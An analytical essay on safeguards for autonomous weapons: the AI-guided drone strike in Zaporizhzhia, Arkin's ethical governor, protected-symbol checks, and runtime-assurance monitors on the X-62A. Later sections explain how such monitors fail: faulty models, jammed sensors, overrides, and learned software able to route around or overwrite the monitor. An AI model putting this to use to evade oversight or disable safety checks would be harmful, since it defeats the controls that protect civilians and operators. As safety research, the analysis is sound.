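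Kushnikov's remark about virtual reality matters because a recogniser trained on simulated scenes may be less accurate over a real city. Simulation lets developers produce many labelled images cheaply, from any angle and in any weather, but it may lack the dirt, glare and clutter of a real petrol station, and the drone's own camera adds blur and vibration. No published account gives an error rate for the Molniya's recogniser, in simulation or over a real city, so nobody outside the programme can tell how much accuracy it loses in real conditions.

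Manufacturers more readily publish the amount of training data. The maker of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this amounts to between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of footage, depending on the frame rate, and they question whether less than ten hours is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. The doubt is fair, but hours are also a poor measure of how varied the data is. If the frames came from continuous 30-second clips at 24 frames per second, they would show only about 1,100 scenes, each in hundreds of nearly identical pictures. If developers selected the frames one by one, as Wood and colleagues think likely, the same number could be far more varied. Neither the frame count nor the running time measures how often the missile mistakes a tractor for a tank.

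Tests can leave the same gap. In September, Ukraine's defence ministry tested drones that take over the last part of an attack after a person has picked the target. According to Hindustan Times, the target was a vehicle with light armour, driving along. Each drone had to find it and lock on from 500 metres or more, then finish the attack with no help from the pilot. This measures whether a drone can hit a valid target. Measuring how often the software locks on to something it should leave alone would require a different test, with civilian vehicles in view and no valid target. The omission is less serious here than it would be for a drone that selects its own target, because a person still decides to attack.

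A designer can also try to make the weapon detect that it is out of its depth. An additional check estimates how far the current image lies from the training images and holds fire if the distance is too great. Suppose such a check stops 80% of attacks in unfamiliar scenes and, by mistake, 5% of attacks in familiar ones. On a test range where every scene is familiar, 5 drones in 100 hold fire. Over a smoky city where 90 scenes in 100 are unfamiliar, about 72 or 73 drones hold fire, and 18 attack in conditions for which nobody trained them. A commander who sees nearly three-quarters of the drones fail to attack will be tempted to relax the check, and relaxing it raises the 18. (These rates are invented too.)

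Even a perfect check of this kind would determine only whether a scene resembles the training images. A propane tank behind a hospital may look exactly like the tanks in those images, so the check would allow the attack, even though people want exclusions for cases like this.

Residents of Zaporizhzhia have started to exploit the same weakness by hanging slanted plastic sheets over gas tanks so that drones will not recognise the shape, according to *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, an article on the Slovenian site 24ur that draws on an Austrian newspaper. This could work, but no published test shows that it does. Its value also depends on whether a drone that finds no match flies on until it crashes or dives at whatever else scores highly, which could be a parked car.

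### A target class that somebody wanted

A petrol station that fuels an army's vehicles may be a military objective, but the published accounts mention no military use of this one.

Several reports suggest that Russian forces meant to hit petrol stations. On the morning of 6 July, hours before the fatal strike, the head of the regional administration said they had been attacking filling stations in the city since early that day and that three people were hurt, according to UNN's *россияне с утра атакуют АЗС в Запорожье, есть пострадавшие* (2026). RegioNews' *Росіяни атакували дроном АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) reported that another drone hit a station there three days later. Beskrestnov said that Russian troops had used another AI-guided model, the V2U, against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026).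 The Zaporizhzhia reports do not establish that all of those drones selected their own targets, but together with the code they make it hard to believe that propane tanks entered the target set by accident.

If so, the recogniser did what its makers wanted, and a more accurate one would have served the same purpose better. An exclusion for petrol stations would have prevented the attack, but the people who sent the drone to one would have had to load it. Help Net Security's opinion piece *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* calls the deliberate use of such weapons against civilians their gravest danger. An exclusion protects civilians from mistakes by an attacker who wants to spare them, but offers little protection from deliberate attacks.

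The technology for sparing objects is also much the same as the technology for finding them. A recogniser that identifies propane tanks so that a weapon can avoid them works equally well for a weapon that attacks them, and changing a weapon from avoiding the tanks to attacking them may take a single line of code. Someone could also use the coordinates on a no-strike list as targets.

Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a drone chooses its own targets. Hindustan Times observes that a drone that does and one that follows an operator's choice can have the same airframe, camera and computer and differ only in software. Evidence about the software would probably come from wreckage after a strike, and in this case specialists could read the software only because it was unencrypted.

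### The miss

The deaths in Zaporizhzhia had at least two causes. Somebody chose a target set that was unlawful or at best doubtful, and the drone then missed the object it had apparently selected. These faults need different remedies, because a drone restricted to lawful targets can still miss a tank and kill people in a house, and greater accuracy does not make an unlawful attack lawful.

A miss can also defeat an exclusion that works as intended, because the weapon hits something other than the object it checked. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station, which suggests a problem with flight control or obstacle detection. However, the published evidence does not rule out that the software mistook something at the foot of the wall for a tank and flew straight at it, which would make the apparent miss a recognition error.

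A hit would not necessarily have killed fewer people, because a strike on full propane tanks could have started a large fire among the cars and customers. The drone strike on the other station on 9 July killed one person, wounded three, and started a fire that burned down the station and several vehicles.

An exclusion could still have reduced the danger from a miss if it covered the target's surroundings as well as the target, for example by forbidding a dive whenever an apartment building stands within a set distance of the aiming point. That distance should depend on the weapon's accuracy, which engineers often express as the radius within which half of all shots land. If misses scatter evenly in all directions in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance of landing farther than a distance *d* from the aiming point is one half raised to the power (*d*/*r*)², where *r* is that radius. With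 a radius of 5 metres, about one shot in 500 lands more than 15 metres away. If smoke, wind or a damaged wing doubles the radius to 10 metres, about one in five does. The designers would have to add the reach of the blast to the distance. They would also have to require an approach path clear of buildings, because the formula does not apply to a drone that flies into an obstacle.

An exclusion triggered by people near the target would have been more direct and harder to build. Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel quoted in *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, points out that a human drone pilot can hesitate or change course at the last moment. The software compares its camera images with the patterns it was trained on and reacts when it finds a match, regardless of who is nearby. A second recogniser for people could in principle stop the attack, but people sheltering against a wall may be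 partly hidden from a fast-approaching camera pointed at something else.

The drone had no radio link. This protected it from jamming, but it also meant the operators could not stop the attack if they saw people at the station, or send an updated no-strike list. Any exclusion therefore had to be on board and working before launch.

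## Arkin's ethical governor and its one-way adaptation

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published an early and detailed design for on-board exclusions in his 2007 report *Governing Lethal Behavior*. The design's main component, the ethical governor, is a program that checks each attack the weapon's other software proposes and blocks any that breaks a rule. Another component, the ethical adaptor, changes the weapon's behaviour after an attack does more harm than expected. The adaptor can only tighten restrictions, so this form of self-modification should never weaken an exclusion.

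The US Army Research Office funded the project as part of a test of Arkin's hypothesis that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more humanely than human soldiers. In the report's conclusions, reproduced in Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), Arkin describes these first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision" and lists ways of adapting the rules among the problems still to solve.

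### How the governor decides

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, compare the governor to the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the software that controls the weapon's behaviour and the hardware that carries out its commands, and it does not look for targets itself. Engineers put similar monitors in flight software.

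In slightly simplified symbols, let *P* be all the responses the weapon could make in a situation, such as turning away, taking a photograph or dropping a bomb. Let *L* be the lethal responses in *P*, and *E* the lethal responses that the rules permit. The governor allows non-lethal responses. If a proposed response is in *L* but not in *E*, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with the null response, which means doing nothing.

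A prohibition specifies when the weapon must not attack, and an obligation specifies when it must. A lethal response belongs to *E* only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. The weapon must also have identified the target with enough certainty, and the expected harm to civilians must be proportionate to the target's importance. To meet the last requirement, the program searches through weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to others. If no combination is acceptable, the weapon holds fire.

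The prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when to shoot. The obligations come only from the rules of engagement, presumably because the laws of war forbid many attacks but do not order any. The weapon therefore may not fire on even a lawful target unless an obligation covers it. Arkin told an interviewer for the Fondazione Bassetti that he starts by assuming the weapon may never fire on its own, and then works out the exceptions.

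The governor therefore combines a permitted list and a forbidden list. A new prohibition can only remove responses from *E*, but a new obligation can add some, so adding rules does not necessarily make the governor more restrictive.

In the prototype, rules based on the laws of war sit in a long-term store, and the design requires two people to authorise any change to them. Rules for a particular mission sit in a short-term store. Every rule is also set to active or inactive, and the governor ignores inactive rules.

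### The cemetery scenario

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, its own robot simulator. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, a drone follows a set flight path with authority to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside marked kill zones. Its control software proposes an attack on every enemy it identifies, so any restraint has to come from the governor.

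The drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. A module converts simulated sensor data, mission parameters and outside information into simple statements, and these are the facts the governor receives:

- the target is inside a kill zone
- the weapon has identified the target with enough certainty
- the target is a group of soldiers
- the target is near a cultural landmark

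One prohibition applies when the weapon has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. Both conditions are met, because the designers counted the cemetery as a landmark. The governor therefore blocks the attack without considering whether an obligation applies. It also reports the reason to the planning software, so that the human commander can learn why.

The logic here is trivial, but producing the four statements is difficult. In a real cemetery, the drone would have to recognise the soldiers as soldiers, and someone would have to have marked the cemetery on the map. The designers also chose a stricter rule than the legal text they started from, which forbids attacks on cultural property. Their rule forbids attacks on anyone near it, so someone has to decide what "near" means. The rule takes no account of the funeral, so the soldiers become targets again once they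 walk far enough from the cemetery, if they are still in the kill zone.

Suppose the cemetery is missing from the map. If the program treats a missing fact as false, as many such programs do, the prohibition does not apply and the attack can go ahead. If a fact required by an obligation is missing, however, the weapon holds fire. Designers could make prohibitions equally cautious by requiring evidence that no landmark is nearby, but then the drone could not fire wherever the map is blank.

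Another scenario shows that an attack can satisfy the governor and still kill civilians. An enemy convoy is near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The program rejects release points from which a 500-pound bomb would damage either building. It chooses one that spares both but may kill the people in the taxi, because its settings allow limited civilian harm for a target of that importance.

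### The adaptor and its guilt variable

The governor evaluates an attack beforehand. The adaptor reacts to the result by updating a number that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they stress that it is only a variable and does not mean the machine feels anything. The number never goes down during a mission, and it goes up when operators or other friendly personnel criticise the weapon's conduct, or when the weapon's own assessment after a strike shows noticeably more damage than it had predicted.

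The adaptor groups weapons by destructive power and gives each group a guilt threshold, lowest for the most destructive. When guilt passes a group's threshold, the adaptor switches off that group for the rest of the mission. When guilt reaches a set maximum, the adaptor switches off all weapons, and the machine can then only do work such as reconnaissance. That restriction lasts until people review the mission, unless an operator overrides it and accepts responsibility.

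In the published example, a robotic helicopter carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It drops a bomb on an enemy unit, having predicted no harm to civilians. Ground troops then find two dead civilians, and the helicopter's own sensors detect a badly damaged building. Each dead civilian adds 1 point of guilt. The unexpected deaths add 50 points and the unexpected damage 25, because each prediction was wrong by one level of severity. The adaptor multiplies the total of 77 by 0.75, the factor for a mission of medium importance, which gives 57.75, enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with Hellfires, more civilians die, and guilt reaches the maximum of 100, so the adaptor disables all the weapons.

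Arkin and colleagues chose these weights arbitrarily, to demonstrate the mechanism. Under them, most of the 57.75 points come from the bad prediction, and only 1.5 come from the deaths themselves. Correctly predicted civilian deaths add 0.75 points each, so it would take more than 130 of them to disable every weapon. The governor is supposed to prevent such attacks in advance, so the adaptor offers little protection if the governor's limits are too permissive. The 57.75-point strike would add only 38.5 points in a mission of high importance, but 77 in one of low importance.

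A programmer who copied the formula literally could also produce an adaptor that never switches anything off. The formula gives any friendly casualty infinite weight, so that a single one disables everything. With no friendly casualties, it multiplies zero by infinity. The example treats the result as zero, but standard computer arithmetic returns an error value called "not a number", which never counts as greater than a threshold.

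### What a one-way update guarantees

Let *E*ₙ(*s*) be the set of lethal responses that the weapon's rules permit in situation *s* after *n* updates. The one-way property can then be restated as

*E*ₙ₊₁(*s*) ⊆ *E*ₙ(*s*) for every situation *s*.

The permitted set after each update is a subset of the set before it, so every later set is a subset of the original, *E*₀(*s*). If *E*₀(*s*) contains no attack on a hospital, no later set does either, however many updates there are and whatever causes them.

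This partly answers the lawyers who argue that no test can verify behaviour a weapon has not yet learned. Reviewers of a weapon with this property can examine the original set and know that later sets will contain nothing new, so they do not need to predict what the weapon will learn. They still cannot check every situation, but updates give them no additional reason to worry. Limits that their owner cannot easily undo also have a use in diplomacy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers them as a way for one state to reassure another.

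The guarantee covers the weapon's options but not the harm it does. After the adaptor disables the bombs, the helicopter may fire a missile it would not otherwise have used. Arkin's group assumed that a less destructive weapon would do less damage, which is reasonable in general, but several missiles could do more harm than one well-placed bomb.

A number that only rises also makes the weapon easy to disarm by mistake. If a robot makes 20 strikes in a mission, and after each there is a 10% chance that its sensors wrongly report damage worth 57.75 points, the chance of at least two false reports is about 61%. Two are enough to reach the maximum. An enemy could also disarm the weapon deliberately by staging civilian damage or sending false criticism over a friendly channel. This failure is fairly safe for civilians near the target, but it may be fatal for troops who depend on the weapon for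 protection, as they depend on Patriot, and the obvious response is to use the override.

An override breaks the one-way property because it restores responses that the adaptor had removed. The review after a mission can also break it, if the reviewers reset the guilt variable and change nothing else. Arkin and colleagues wanted that review to add prohibitions based on what had gone wrong, which would make some of the tightening permanent, but they had not built this part.

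### When the recogniser changes and the rules do not

The governor applies its rules to the recogniser's description of a scene, not to the scene itself. The adaptor can shrink the set of descriptions that lead to an attack, but the set of real scenes that lead to one also depends on the recogniser. If the recogniser changes, that set can grow even while the rules become stricter.

Relabelling an ambulance as a truck avoids a prohibition in this way, and retraining can also trigger an obligation. Suppose the recogniser classifies some farmers carrying long tools through a kill zone, far from any landmark, as civilians, so no obligation applies. Developers then retrain it to find soldiers in poor light, and it now classifies the same farmers as soldiers. An obligation now applies and the governor permits the attack, although nobody has changed a rule and the guilt variable is still zero.

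Retraining would not affect the cemetery's protection if the weapon took the location from a map instead of recognising gravestones by camera.

Designers could extend the one-way property to the recogniser by keeping every old version. The weapon would attack only if every version identified a target, and it would hold fire if any version identified something protected. An update could then never add an attack, as long as everything else stayed the same. But as versions accumulated, the weapon would miss more and more targets. If each version recognises 90% of enemy tanks and their errors are independent, five versions will agree on only about 59%. Real versions would probably share many errors, so the loss would be smaller. The weapon also could never learn to attack a new type of enemy vehicle unless people deliberately loosened the restriction, and they would have to check the result.

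The adaptor also depends on recognition, because it can respond only after harm has occurred and somebody has detected it. In the helicopter example, ground troops found the two bodies. If they hadn't, the adaptor would have counted only the damage to the building and added 18.75 points instead of 57.75, which might not have been enough to disable the bombs.

### Objections to the governor

Arkin and colleagues assume that a weapon will be able to tell lawful targets from other objects and estimate its own uncertainty, though they admit that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations. They expected machines to outperform people eventually, through faster processing, more kinds of sensors and information shared across a network. The 2003 shootdown of the F/A-18 is a reason for caution about sharing information, because matching reports from two Patriot batteries made everyone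 more confident in the same mistake.

Even perfect recognition would not settle whether an attack is proportionate. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of attempts to program ethical behaviour, concludes that no known governor could make that judgement. Arkin's search procedure can find the least harmful way to attack a target, but it relies on a table of permitted damage, written by people beforehand, to determine whether that harm is acceptable. This may still be useful, since a human commander could approve the table and take responsibility for it. But a table with a few levels of importance and damage leaves out most of what a commander would consider when deciding whether to attack.

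Nallur also objects that designers who write rules in advance cannot anticipate every situation. Arkin's governor partly addresses this, because the weapon does not fire on an object that fits no obligation, but it can still fire on something unforeseen that resembles a target. Rules can also contradict each other, which Nallur notes has made it hard to guarantee the behaviour of governors based on formal logic. Arkin's design avoids the most dangerous contradiction by checking prohibitions first, so the weapon holds fire whenever a prohibition and an obligation both apply.

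The comparison with Watt's governor has a weakness. The owner of a steam engine wants it to stay within safe limits because it may otherwise burst, but a commander may gain from an attack that the ethical governor forbids, and so has a reason to switch it off. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) addresses this with another component, the responsibility advisor, which informs operators of changes to the rules and handles overrides. Hyman, a technology writer who interviewed Arkin, describes a message that would go to military lawyers for review, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks. The message would not restrain an army that orders such attacks, though it might restrain an operator whose army punishes them.

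Other critics reject the weapons altogether. Fleischman's *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* criticises the ethical governor, among other ideas. A governor does not resolve the objection that no machine should decide to kill, however well the machine follows the rules.

The experiments settle few of these disputes. Arkin's group ran the governor and the adaptor only in simulation, with invented weapon data, and the simulator supplied facts that a real weapon would struggle to obtain. The tests showed that the programs follow their rules, a modest but necessary result. No armed force is publicly known to have fielded either program. When Hyman asked whether the US Defense Department would use the design, Arkin said that researchers hand in a project and "get little or no feedback".

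### Protected symbols and the "minimally just" proposal

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have proposed a narrower design, a "minimally just" weapon that would recognise protected symbols, such as the red cross, and other clear cases in which it must not attack. In Arkin's terms, it would need a few prohibitions and no obligations. It would not have to work out whether an attack was justified or proportionate, so Nallur's objection about proportionality does not apply to it. People, or some other part of the weapon, would still have to choose lawful targets.

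The two designs also fail differently. If Arkin's governor wrongly accepts a lorry as a tank, it may allow an attack it was supposed to prevent. If a minimal design misses a red cross, the result is the same as having no check, provided nobody took more risks because of the check. Article 36's proposal that commanders estimate civilian harm as though the exclusions did not work would suit the minimal design well.

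Suppose a weapon's other software proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 5 are on marked ambulances and the rest are lawful. A symbol recogniser detects 80% of the ambulances and wrongly detects a red cross on 1% of the other targets. It stops 4 of the 5 wrongful attacks and about 10 lawful ones, so at these invented rates most of the attacks it stops are lawful. This is the base-rate problem again, but here most of the errors leave a lawful target unattacked. A commander who sees only those errors may still conclude that the exclusion does not work and ask for its removal.

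An unmarked ambulance is also legally protected, because the emblem only signals that protection. The weapon must therefore never treat the absence of a symbol as evidence that an object is a lawful target.

Fighters could also misuse the symbols by painting red crosses on ammunition lorries. The laws of war already forbid this, and soldiers face the same deception, but a person can notice that a supposed ambulance is firing a machine gun, while a simple symbol check holds fire regardless. The side using the weapon may tolerate a few false ambulances, but will probably switch off the check if there are many, leaving real ambulances without its protection. The exclusion therefore works best when misuse is rare or when somebody investigates and punishes it. The weapon could help investigators by saving the image that made it hold fire, if it can send the image back.

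A coded radio beacon would be harder to forge than paint, and software could read it without interpreting a picture. But it would share the weaknesses of the friend-or-foe system that failed to protect the Tornado, because a beacon can lose power and a weapon can lack the right codes. It would also reveal the ambulance's location to the enemy. It could still help if used alongside the painted emblem, as long as either one was enough to stop an attack.

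A list of protected symbols suits one-way updating. Adding an emblem or a beacon code to the list can only prevent attacks, so a weapon could safely accept additions during a mission, though an enemy might try to send false ones. Retraining the network that recognises the emblems could also allow attacks that were previously prevented.

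## A fixed safety monitor around learning software in the X-62A test aircraft

Arkin's governor blocked forbidden attacks only in simulation, but a similar safeguard, called runtime assurance, has flown on real aircraft for years. A controller that nobody has fully verified, such as a human pilot or a neural network, proposes an action. A small, verified program checks whether the action would take the aircraft past a limit, and if so, a simple backup manoeuvre replaces it. The method is relevant to self-modification because its guarantee does not depend on what the controller has learned.

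### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) begins with an incident over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

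Auto GCAS follows a design called the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described in the 1990s. A Simplex system has a primary controller, a backup controller, a monitor, and a switch that selects which controller's commands reach the machine. In the F-16, the pilot is the primary controller and the backup is a single fixed manoeuvre. The monitor keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system starts the manoeuvre.

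The designers gave the system three goals, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. One pilot warned that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which helps explain why preventing collisions comes last. To find out what pilots would tolerate, the designers had them dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They concluded that a recovery would not bother pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The system also stays inactive during landing and refuelling, and pilots can switch it off.

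### Braking before a boundary

Suppose a drone is flying straight towards a boundary it must not cross. The monitor has to check whether the drone can still stop in time. If it checks only the drone's position, it will act too late, because a drone flying at full speed one metre short of the boundary is still within bounds but can no longer avoid crossing.

Let *d* be the distance to the boundary in metres, *v* the speed towards it in metres per second, and *a* the strongest braking the drone can manage. Stopping from speed *v* takes *v*²/(2*a*) metres. The drone's state *x* consists of its distance and speed, and the safety function is

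*h*(*x*) = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*).

This is the distance that would remain to the boundary after the drone stopped. If the drone is moving away from the boundary, *h* is *d*. The safe region contains every state in which *h* is zero or more, and the monitor allows an action only if *h* will still be zero or more afterwards. Hobbs and colleagues use the same function, in different units, for a car approaching a wall.

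Suppose the drone can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It is 50 metres from the boundary and moving towards it at 20 metres per second. Its learned controller keeps proposing to accelerate towards the boundary at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks each proposal for the next tenth of a second.

| Time | Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | *h* (m) | Monitor's decision |
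|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 10.0 | |
| 0.1 s | 48.0 | 20.5 | 42.0 | 6.0 | Allow |
| 0.2 s | 45.9 | 21.0 | 44.1 | 1.8 | Allow |
| 0.3 s (predicted) | 43.8 | 21.5 | 46.2 | −2.4 | Block and brake |

The monitor blocks the third proposal, so the drone begins braking 0.2 seconds after the start. During full braking, the distance left and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so *h* stays at 1.8 and the drone stops 1.8 metres short of the boundary.

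A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so designers can instead have it keep flying in a circle. The monitor checks whether the aircraft can still reach such a circle without crossing the boundary.

Switching suddenly to full braking is rough on the machine and its passengers. A gentler method limits how fast *h* may fall, and changes the proposed action as little as possible to respect that limit. If *u* is the drone's acceleration towards the boundary, *h* changes at a rate of −*v*(1 + *u*/*a*). Suppose the designer requires this rate to be at least −*kh*, where *k* is a constant that sets how early the method intervenes. Rearranging gives

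*u* ≤ *a*(*kh*/*v* − 1).

Let *k* be 1 per second. At 100 metres from the boundary and 20 metres per second, *h* is 60 and the limit on *u* is 10, which is more than the drone can produce, so the limit has no effect. At 50 metres and the same speed, *h* is 10 and the limit is −2.5, so the drone has to brake at at least half strength. When *h* reaches zero, the limit is −5, which is full braking. Engineers call a function like *h* a control barrier function.

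### The X-62A flights

The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the aircraft's main safeguard is a set of "safety trips" that engineers originally proved in the late 1990s. They monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. In 2022 the aircraft received new computers that could run machine-learning models, but the school left the safety trips as they were.

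The first flights under machine-learning control took place between 1 and 16 December 2022. The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) reports 12 flights for two programmes. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory engaged a simulated opponent beyond visual range, and software from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) fought simulated opponents at close range. Both kept the aircraft inside real airspace boundaries.

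DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The official announcement, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), says the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across those flights, an average of about 5,000 lines between flights. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily, updated the flight controls overnight and flew the result the next morning. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the safety trips made this pace possible by letting new versions fly within hours without raising airworthiness problems.

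In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed in a head-on pass, they were little more than a second apart.

The public record of limit violations is favorable but sparse. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. Breaking Defense (2024) cites a DARPA video claiming that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Neither claim rules out automatic safety trips, and no public account gives a count of them. If these trips were frequent, the monitor was working but the learned controller was not yet reliable.

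Twenty-one flights were also too few to prove much by themselves. An aircraft with a 13% chance of breaking a limit on each flight would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 21 without breaking one. That calculation assumes the software was the same on every flight, but it changed. The case for safety therefore relied mostly on the trips, whose record went back more than 20 years. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the AI agents "completely unproven robots" but told The Air Current that every test counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

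*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes five later flights on the same aircraft, which tested a monitor in 14 scenarios with limits on acceleration, altitude and geographic position. The monitor continuously predicts whether a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, would still keep the aircraft within its limits. As the margin shrinks, it gradually mixes the backup's commands with the pilot's. All the limits held, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The pilot was human, so the tests did not show how well the monitor would work with a learned controller, though its calculation does not depend on which kind is flying.

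Two more test programmes flew in April 2026. In one, an AI agent used infrared sensor data to guide the X-62A through 27 intercepts of a live T-38 jet in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Earlier tests had mostly used simulated targets because real sensor data is often ambiguous and incomplete, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. The other programme, which is closer to the subject of exclusions, tested rules to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking operational limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, which reprints a Test Pilot School release. The release does not specify the limits or how often the software tried to cross them.

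### Why the controller can change

The argument for the guarantee is short:

1. The aircraft starts in the safe region, where *h* is zero or more.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to, and allows the action if that state is also in the safe region.
3. Otherwise, the backup takes over. Its designers have shown that it keeps the aircraft in the safe region from any state in that region.
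4. The next state is therefore in the safe region in both cases, and the argument repeats from the second step.

The argument does not depend on how the controller chose its action, so it applies equally to a controller that developers have retrained, one that has rewritten itself, and one that is trying to cross the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore do not need to repeat the verification when the primary controller changes. A fixed monitor allows the controller to change in any way, whereas Arkin's adaptor can only shrink the permitted set.

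The argument relies on the monitor's model of the aircraft. Suppose the drone's brakes are worn and provide only 4 metres per second squared. When the monitor starts braking 45.9 metres from the boundary at 21 metres per second, the drone needs about 55 metres to stop. It crosses the boundary by about 9 metres, although the monitor had calculated that it would stop 1.8 metres short. A cautious designer would base the calculation on the weakest plausible braking. With *a* set to 4, *h* is already zero at the start of the example, so the monitor brakes immediately and the drone stops in time. However, the drone then turns back earlier than it usually needs to.

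Modelling errors may matter more with a learned controller than with a cautious pilot. If training rewards speed, the controller may learn to fly close to the limit much of the time, where a small error in *h* can cause a violation.

The monitor also needs accurate sensors. Auto GCAS checks the systems it relies on and stays inactive if one has failed, because a recovery based on bad data could fly the aircraft into the ground. This makes sense with a pilot aboard, but a weapon's monitor should block attacks when it loses reliable data. Otherwise, an enemy could disable an exclusion by jamming a sensor.

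Finally, the monitor must keep its authority over the output, so the learned software must not be able to send commands to the controls by another route or overwrite the monitor's code. Engineers working on the Little Bird helicopter set out to prove that other software could not do this. The X-62A also had people who could intervene. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar planned test, with a neural network constrained by a filter for collisions and geographic limits, a set of safety trips and a human safety pilot. A munition's monitor would have to work without a safety pilot.

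Separate monitors can also conflict. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft about to hit the ground near a forbidden zone might pull up and enter the zone. This is a sensible priority for a crewed aircraft, but an armed drone might do better to crash in an empty field than fly over a crowded one.

### Shields for software that learns by trial and error

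In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. The software can do harm while learning as well as afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposes placing a monitor called a shield around the learner. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or check each action the learner chooses and replace it only if it is unsafe.

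To build a shield, designers need a simplified model of the environment, which a program uses to work out which states are safe. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has some strategy that avoids every forbidden state, whatever the environment does. The drone example uses the same idea, with full braking as the strategy.

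*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the method to small simulated worlds. In one, an agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava, but the ground is slippery and a step may take it somewhere unintended. The software therefore calculates probabilities, and designers choose a risk threshold. In another, an adversary chases the agent, and the software computes the shield for the worst the adversary could do. It computes each shield once, before training.

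A shield computed in advance may stop working when the environment changes. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several attempts to deal with this, including shields that adapt and shields for systems whose dynamics are unknown in advance. An adaptive shield may fit the real world better, but it is no longer a fixed monitor, so the four-step argument does not cover it. One solution would be to put a fixed shield with very cautious assumptions around the adaptive one. The adaptive shield could then block additional actions but never permit one that the fixed shield forbids.

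### From position to "this is an ambulance"

Most runtime assurance protects the vehicle itself. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing filters focus on dangers such as collisions. Its method checks whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle complete its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. A weapon needs this kind of monitor because it can fly safely towards a target it should not attack.

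Exclusions based on place and time suit this kind of monitor well. It can measure the distance to a forbidden valley or the time until a ceasefire begins, and calculate whether the weapon can still turn back. For a ceasefire, the safety function could be the time remaining minus the time needed to break off an attack.

An exclusion for ambulances is different because the monitor would need a recogniser to identify them. The four-step argument would then prove only that the weapon never attacks anything the recogniser labels an ambulance.

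Designers could give the monitor its own recogniser and never retrain it. This would be better than sharing one network, because changes to the targeting software could not alter the labels the monitor uses. But wrongful attacks could still increase. Suppose the monitor's recogniser detects 90% of ambulances. If the targeting software proposes 1,000 attacks, 10 of them on ambulances by mistake, the monitor stops 9 and misses 1. If, after retraining, 50 of the next 1,000 proposals are attacks on ambulances, the same monitor stops 45 and misses 5.

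The increase could be larger if the two recognisers tend to miss the same ambulances. A position check with accurate data avoids this problem because it stops 50 forbidden attacks as reliably as it stops 10, however bad the targeting software's proposals become.

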